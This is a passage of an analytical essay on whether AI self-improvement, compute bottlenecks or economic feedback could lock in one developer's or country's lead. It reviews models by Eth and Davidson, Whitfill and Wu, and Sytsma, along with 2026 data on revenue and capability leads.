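If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the developer with the best system may also improve it fastest. Its lead might then become entrenched (premise 3). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build smarter AI.

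A weak version of this process already exists. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. A saving that small hardly affects a race. This process could make a lead permanent only if each improvement brought the next one sooner and the follower could not catch up in the meantime.

### When progress feeds on itself

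In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. They ask whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster if the number of chips stayed fixed.

Eth and Davidson's simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and a little over one month. If that pattern continued without limit, all the doublings together would take only eight months. Eth and Davidson call this accelerating progress a software intelligence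 explosion.

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and in the second it grows more slowly. Eth and Davidson measure this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If C is cumulative effort, software grows in proportion to C^r. AI researchers running on fixed chips produce research in proportion to the quality of their software, so

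dC/dt = kC^r

where k is a constant. The growth rate of C is therefore kC^(r−1), which rises over time only if r is greater than 1. In other words, each doubling of cumulative effort has to more than double the software. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer if r = 0.7 and 37% shorter if r = 3.

No real process reaches infinity, and r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. The largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times their estimate of the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, so AI training may be able to become much more efficient. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model the distance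 to the limit, along with r, the initial speed-up and the losses from having many researchers work in parallel.

### Is r greater than one?

Researchers can estimate r from decades of past software improvements. Eth and Davidson start with image recognition, for which Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch AI's estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get about 4 by dividing efficiency growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They ask readers to be especially cautious about that figure.

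They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better training after the initial phase might double r, and improvements in what models can do, rather than how efficiently they run, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. But the supply of chips grew every year during the period of historical gains, so they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed supply. They put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

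The final range spans the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the distance between most of the measured values and 1. The data therefore don't show whether progress would accelerate, but they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

Training time could also help a follower, since new systems can take months to train. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay separately from the strength of the feedback, because strong feedback can still act slowly. By Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, if the first training run takes two months and each later run is 25% shorter than the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each is only 10% shorter, they would fit into 20 months.

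People may also remain necessary for some of the work. If AI takes over 95% of research tasks, people can put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%, but research can't run more than twenty times faster until AI takes over some of those tasks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by assuming that better AI both produces more research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

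### From a lead to a gap

If capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, a lead in time and the gap in capability are related by

gap = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a leader three months ahead is 1.7 times as capable as its follower. If progress becomes ten times faster, capability doubles every twelve days, and the same three-month lead makes the leader about 180 times as capable. A follower could therefore stay three months behind and still become much weaker relative to the leader.

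Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this idea to argue that a project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual transition, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of between four months and three years could be enough, he argued, partly because the project could keep its discoveries to itself. He was responding to people who thought that only a sudden jump by a single project could produce such an advantage.

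The steady-growth formula leaves out how the gap develops when growth itself is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a leader automates its research, its first software doubling takes a month, and a follower takes the same path exactly three months later. Under Eth and Davidson's model, the gap in software develops like this:

| Value of r | Gap after 3 months | After 5 months | After 12 months |
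|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.3 times | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |
| 1.4 | 15 times | about 630 times | set by physical limits |

The follower stays three months behind in all of these cases, but the gap in progress changes. If r is below 1, the gap is widest when the follower starts and then closes, because three months matter less and less as progress slows. If r is above 1, which is also the condition for an explosion, the gap keeps widening even though the follower is accelerating too.

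### What could keep the gap small

The lead might not stay constant. If copying, theft and independent discovery also became ten times faster, a three-month lead would shrink to nine days, and the gap would still be 1.7 times. Kokotajlo's argument fails in that case, and he later wrote that one of its key steps was importantly flawed. Some kinds of copying probably would speed up, because a follower with good AI researchers could use them to work out how the leader's system was built. But a leader that expected an explosion would have strong reasons to stop publishing, and might stop selling access to its best model.

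A ratio of 180 is also less decisive than it may sound. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If better software has the same effect as more compute, a 180-fold gap equals about 34 points, twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This would be a very valuable lead, equal to roughly two and a half years of progress at the recent pace. The leader could instead use the extra efficiency to run 180 copies of a model for every one its rival runs. Either way, turning this advantage into weapons or income would take time.

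The skills that improve fastest may also be the wrong ones for gaining power. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep speeding up AI research. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so a leader might advance quickly in these fields and slowly in those where answers are harder to check. Coding ability may be enough for a state that wants cyber weapons, but running factories or planning a military campaign requires broader skills.

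An acceleration can be brief if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the compute. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at, and progress then slows until it can improve the rest. A spurt that ended early would leave the follower time to catch up.

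### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas to find out which ones improve a model, and tests use compute. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu put this objection into a model in which algorithms of quality A improve at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

K is research compute and L is labour, including the work of AI copies. F combines the two into research effort. The exponent φ captures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, λ captures the losses from working in parallel, and θ is a constant. If labour can readily replace compute, algorithms improve explosively when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the condition r > 1 in another form. But if labour and compute must be used together, extra labour eventually stops raising F. An explosion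 then requires φ to be greater than 1, in which case human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

One study uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace labour with compute, or compute with labour. Its measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 if the two can readily replace each other and zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions. The first model gives 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute. The second gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that labour could hardly replace compute at all.

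The first model counts compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, which suggests that they were replacing labour with compute. The second model counts experiments close to the size of the largest models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because the models grew, yet companies spent a growing share on them, which suggests that companies could not do without these experiments. Whitfill and Wu note one reason to doubt the first model, which is that adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation changed the answer, and it should not have if the model were right.

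Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both come from 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The difference may be partly due to how each source defines an experiment.

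The most detailed reply to the objection, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), appeared a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. Davidson begins with the limit that a compute bottleneck would put on the speed of progress. Economists often describe how well two inputs can replace each other with a number, ρ, which is negative if both are needed. If AI researchers and compute matter equally, an unlimited supply of AI researchers with fixed compute could speed up progress by at most 2^(−1/ρ) times. In an estimate from American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, so the ceiling would be about six times today's speed.

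Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failed ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the system. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times or higher. Compute would then hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. However, he bases this range mainly on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

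Davidson's strongest argument is that the supposedly fixed input, experiments, grows as software improves. When software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. He also doubts that progress is limited by experiments near the size of the largest models. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

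The bottleneck could also lie in the algorithms. Some improvements work well only in large models, as the comparison between the Transformer and older designs suggested. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. In that case, once algorithmic quality exceeds compute, even a perfect AI researcher could not raise capability further without more compute.

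Even a mild dependence on compute can be enough to stop an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for a third. AI labour then has to grow eightfold to double research effort. This cuts the returns that matter for the feedback loop by about a factor of three, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose testing such assumptions, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

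Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck. He counts only a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, as an explosion, so a smaller acceleration is more likely.

### Who gains from a bottleneck

A compute bottleneck would slow the leader's acceleration, but it would also make compute more important in deciding who leads. Suppose a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute steals the leader's best model. The follower has closed the gap in software but can still run only a fifth as many experiments, so the leader would start to pull ahead again. However, research speeds up less than proportionally with extra compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times faster.

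The bottleneck therefore strengthens premise 1 but weakens the fastest version of premise 3. Developers would have good reason to keep buying chips, but a lead would grow over years, and a follower could respond by building data centres. A software explosion, by contrast, could happen inside existing data centres, and Eth and Davidson warn that governments tracking only chips might miss it.

If experiments were the bottleneck, American developers with similar amounts of compute would probably stay close together, because none could run many more experiments than its rivals. China, however, could copy American software and still lack the chips to keep up, which is one reason export controls matter more if the bottleneck is real.

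### What the evidence of 2026 shows

By AI companies' own measures, AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam also sees little improvement in how OpenAI's models perform on real research tasks.

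AI use looks heavier by other measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI's internal coding agents used a share of its research compute 100 times larger in July 2026 than six months earlier. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code and compute are inputs to research, so if they grow quickly and progress doesn't speed up, research is yielding less per unit of input.

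Models are also getting better at making research decisions. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, still describe low success rates on complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

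- how much software improves when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when software improves

Progress accelerates without further growth in compute or staff if the product of three quantities is greater than 1. The first is the growth in software efficiency relative to the growth in research effort, which is 1 because both have grown about threefold a year. The second is the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is about 6.5 on that index's scale, so each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

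Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

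The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point, above the threshold.

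The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's review suggests, instead of threefold, and research effort has still grown threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and Anthropic's self-reported figure would meet it. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold since coding agents became common, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is better evidence that the loop was weak in 2025 than that it will stay weak.

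Forecasts are also inconclusive. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor without human help and still take longer to build each generation than the last.

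## Economic feedback that could make a lead permanent

A lead in AI could also become permanent without AI speeding up its own development. The leader earns more from its AI, spends part of the income on compute, and uses the compute to pull further ahead. RAND calls the result a decisive economic advantage, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when this would happen.

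### Two blocs and four gaps

The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, each of which could be a country or an alliance. AI can do any work that people can do. Sytsma tracks four gaps between the blocs:

- technology, or how capable each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how widely each economy uses AI
- hardware, or how much infrastructure each bloc has to run AI on
- capital, or how many other productive assets, such as factories, each bloc has per person

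Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

The two λ terms describe how each gap behaves on its own. If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If better AI sped up AI research enough to outweigh this copying, λ₁ would be positive and the gap would tend to widen. The deployment gap tends to close (λ₂ is negative) as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts existing ones. The other two terms link the gaps. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the models (β), and better models are used more widely (ρ).

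Both gaps close only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

As in Richardson's arms race, the forces that shrink the gaps have to outweigh those that feed them.

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap on its own would halve about every three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the blocs converge. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and they diverge. The table shows the leader's income per person as a multiple of the follower's if the leader starts 28% ahead in both technology and deployment and capital adjusts at once.

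| Years | β = ρ = 0.1 | β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 40 |

The two cases differ only in how strongly use and quality reinforce each other, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. AI does not improve itself in either case, and the follower copies equally well in both. The fortyfold gap depends partly on the model's simple form, in which copying gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

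### When income buys hardware

A bloc that uses more and more AI eventually runs short of chips and power. In the model, a hardware shortage limits how much AI each bloc can use, so the leader can stay ahead only by building faster. What matters then is μ, which measures how strongly an income gap feeds the hardware gap, and λ₃, the hardware gap's own tendency to close. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps widen when

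βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and β is 0.3, the tipping point is μ = 0.08. On Sytsma's scale, that corresponds to investing about 8% of GDP in AI infrastructure every year. The four largest American builders plan to spend 2% of US GDP in 2026. With β = 1, the strongest learning effect in the simulations, the tipping point falls to about 3%.

A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader, because a follower with less income cannot expand its hardware supply as fast. But this loop can be very slow. With β = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, a leader that starts 28% ahead in both technology and hardware, and so 65% ahead in income, would have only 2.6 times the follower's income after 20 years.

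Slow investment in other capital, such as factories, delays the income gap between blocs. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot make diverging blocs converge.

A bloc could gain from these loops without having the best models. Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale. Export controls that kept the best models from China might therefore not prevent it from gaining an advantage. An efficient model like DeepSeek's can also close a gap in capability without narrowing the gap in data centres.

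### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which it gained in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. In the last column below, the lower figure in each range is for slow capital adjustment and the higher one is for fast adjustment.

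| Head start | Runs that converge | Runs with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly affects how many runs converge. The remaining runs diverge so slowly that few people would call the result dominance. After 20 years, the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's.

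In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λ₁ was positive, which Sytsma treats as a sign of self-improving AI. The other 82 runs reached the gap without a positive λ₁, 80 of them through hardware and two through deployment alone. They took longer, with a median of about 14.5 years compared with 10 for the runs where λ₁ was positive.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income had reached five times its own. One response, denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In its strongest form, denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without self-improving AI but only 11.5% of those with it. Another response, containment, discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 19.3% and 0.8% of those cases, respectively.

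Denial fails against self-improving AI because the strongest version lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ can be as high as 0.5, so it usually stays positive and the gap keeps widening. Acting earlier helps somewhat, as strong denial prevents about a quarter of these outcomes if the follower starts while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force, but force mattered a great deal in the cases without self-improving AI. Weak denial prevented 30% of those cases at the same fivefold gap.

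The high success rate of denial creates a problem for premise 3. A decisive economic advantage is, by definition, one that a follower cannot undo with any policy open to it. If denial works more than nine times in ten, most of those leads were not locked in. The strength of this objection depends on whether a real follower could carry out denial with a fifth of the leader's income. At present the United States, the leader, is the one restricting chips. A follower would need similar control over something the leader could not do without.

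### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The share of simulations that reach a hundredfold gap, 39% to 62%, depends on the parameter ranges that Sytsma chose, so it is not the probability that such a gap will happen. The range for λ₁ matters most. It runs from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so λ₁ is positive in about 62% of runs. Because λ₂ is always negative, λ₁λ₂ is negative in those runs and cannot exceed βρ, so the choice of range alone makes all of them diverge. Slightly more than half of the remaining runs converge.

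The upper limit of 0.5 rests on a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software has recently progressed at about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and assumes that automated research would quadruple that rate, adding 4.2. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader, which leaves about 0.5. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be 0.2.

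Roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 draws in Sytsma's simulations had a positive λ₁, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 or so did. A reader who thinks self-improvement of this kind is less likely, and gives it a 20% chance, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 20% of runs, compared with 51% in the simulations. So the model's main result depends on whether AI speeds up AI research faster than followers can copy it, which is still an open question.

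There is even less evidence for the other terms. Sytsma drew β and ρ from the range 0 to 1 and says these effects have no empirical precedent. The model also leaves out third countries and trade in goods, and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. If people remain important to production, extra AI adds less to output and the gaps widen more slowly.

The model also measures income rather than power. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not let the leader compel anyone and need not be permanent. Outside estimates put income per person in the United States at roughly a hundred times that of North Korea, which still has a nuclear deterrent. But a rich enough leader could buy a great deal of power. If two blocs started out equal and the leader became a hundred times richer, a tenth of its annual income spent on hardware would be ten times the follower's entire yearly output.

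### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson considers a more extreme outcome in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), namely whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He presents his answers as tentative.

If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But AI that can do all cognitive and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Davidson thinks growth could then become faster as an economy gets larger, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. In his simplest version, output at time t is

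Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. An economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country produces 60% of the world's output and everyone else together produces 40%. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, the others' has grown only two and a half times, and the leader's share is 86%. When the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

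This feedback works only for a country or bloc that produces more than half of the world's output. Otherwise, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster than the leader. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

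A leader that stopped trading would also lose goods it cannot make itself, such as the Dutch machines used in chipmaking. Davidson argues that it might accept this loss. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have the largest share, and with output doubling at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could also separate its economy from the others gradually.

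Davidson finds it much harder to answer a different objection, that other countries can copy what the leader invents. The leader's own companies would help them do it. An American AI company could earn a lot by teaching German factory workers to build better robots. The robots, and the factories that build the next generation of them, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks an alliance might block such sales to authoritarian rivals, as it already does with chips, or a small group that had seized power might block them for its own benefit.

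A commenter on *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, expects less copying once AI systems do all the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. This is a fair point about research secrets, but competitors could still copy a robot by buying one and taking it apart.

Even a successful leader could lose its lead once its technology approached physical limits, because its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and the rest can only be captured in space. That would be lock-in in the full sense of premise 3, but rivals would have to let the leader take resources that would make it unbeatable.

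### Revenue as a flywheel

Companies might benefit from a similar loop. Revenue buys compute, compute helps produce better models, and better models bring in more revenue. If each of these effects were strong, the company with the most revenue would keep widening its lead.

Economic research on market concentration predicts a milder result, in which a few companies dominate rather than one. In a 1991 study of 20 food and drink industries in six countries, the economist John Sutton argued that where companies compete through large fixed costs, such as advertising or research, a growing market mostly leads them to spend more instead of making room for many new competitors. A few large companies therefore dominate however big the market becomes. Frontier AI fits this description because training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

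The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a strong flywheel, because OpenAI had more revenue at first and still lost its lead. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $1 billion, and OpenAI's was several times larger. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion by May 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it reached $81 billion in November. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI ended the same month at $50 billion. The two companies count revenue differently, so the exact ratio between them is unreliable, but accounting cannot explain growth on this scale.

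A company can buy compute before it has the revenue to pay for it if investors supply the difference. OpenAI still depends on investors, since it lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. As long as investors are willing to fund followers, the leader's higher revenue gives it less of an advantage.

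Customers also respond quickly to new models. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. GPT-6.2 then disappointed users, and annualised revenue stayed flat for two months, leaving it nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. This supports the flywheel's link from better models to revenue. But if one weak release can stop a company's growth, a revenue lead is also easy to lose.

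The link from compute to revenue looks weaker. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion. Yet OpenAI has the smaller revenue. But commitments for future years are weak evidence of how much compute each company has today, and OpenAI's could still pay off.

This feedback loop may now be working for Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were up 300%. Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure spending was therefore about 3.7 times as high as a year earlier. By the third quarter Anthropic's operating loss was only $567 million, so it could pay for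 far more of its compute out of sales than OpenAI could. It then raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI has not widened proportionally so far. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, after growth of more than 140% the quarter before. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, so Anthropic's was about 1.7 times as large in both quarters. OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, which limits what its rivals can charge and therefore how much they can reinvest. Two quarters are too few to rule out a feedback loop, but a strong one should have begun to raise the ratio.

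Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might gain by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to use that monopoly to build factories and robots before a competitor caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and its machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they took a year to double, which is roughly what Davidson expects soon after AI matches human abilities, it would need almost nine years to pass the rest of the world.

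Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong security reasons to intervene. He later judged it somewhat more likely because a company might go through a software explosion first and so have much better AI when it started building. In late 2026, no company had the monopoly that the scenario begins with. Anthropic had overtaken a much larger rival in less than two years, and OpenAI was cutting prices to win customers back.

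## How long leads have lasted so far

OpenAI lost its lead in revenue within two years, but premise 3 depends more on leads in capability. Scores for the best models go back to early 2023, so we can check whether those leads have been growing.

If a lead helps its holder pull further ahead, leads should lengthen and fewer developers should stay near the top. The think tank CNAS (2025) predicted a self-reinforcing cycle that would widen the gap between the United States and China, because a country with more compute can train better models, use them more widely and run more experiments.

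If capabilities spread quickly instead, leads should be short and stay about the same length. A follower would trail by the time it takes to work out what the leader did and train a model to match. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks this is already happening. *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!*, published by Faster, Please!, quotes him as saying that the contest for the best model has reached "a sort of equilibrium", in which Chinese developers copy frontier capabilities and give them away within months.

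A lead can also stay stable without any copying, because a constant ratio of compute produces a constant delay. A stable lead is therefore evidence of diffusion only if it is shorter than the difference in compute alone would produce.

### Leads between companies

GPT-4 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times. Epoch AI finds that the median model held first place for about seven weeks and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the improvement from one leader to the next has shrunk.

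These figures exaggerate how often companies lose the lead, because they include cases in which a company replaced its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days. Judging by the published scores, a series of OpenAI models also held first place from December 2025 until at least mid-June 2026. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

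Still, no company has since held a lead as long as GPT-4's, and recent leads have been narrow. In June 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held first place at some point since February 2024. Meta is not far behind. In April 2026, its Muse Spark scored almost as well as OpenAI's best model had four months earlier.

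More compute has not guaranteed a lead. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 still scored higher, with 150 to Grok 4's 147.

### Leads over open models

Anyone can download an open model, so the lag between closed and open models is a useful measure of how quickly capabilities spread. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. An earlier Epoch AI study from October 2025 found a lag of three months. The one-month increase is too small to show that leads are lengthening. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months.

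The true lag may be somewhat longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson also report an average gap of 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at the index's recent pace. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open model released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro used only about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

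### Leads between the United States and China

Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, almost exactly what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months before.

Other measures make the two countries look nearly equal:

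- Stanford's AI Index put the American advantage at about 2.7% in March 2026, according to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*. It used Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
- Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
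- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave a figure of around 3% in October.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the scales have no natural zero. On Arena, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the gap would rise from 2.7% to more than 8% without any change in the models. Arena's points work like Elo ratings, so a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3.7-Max was 5% below the leading model when it came out, which corresponded to about six months of progress.

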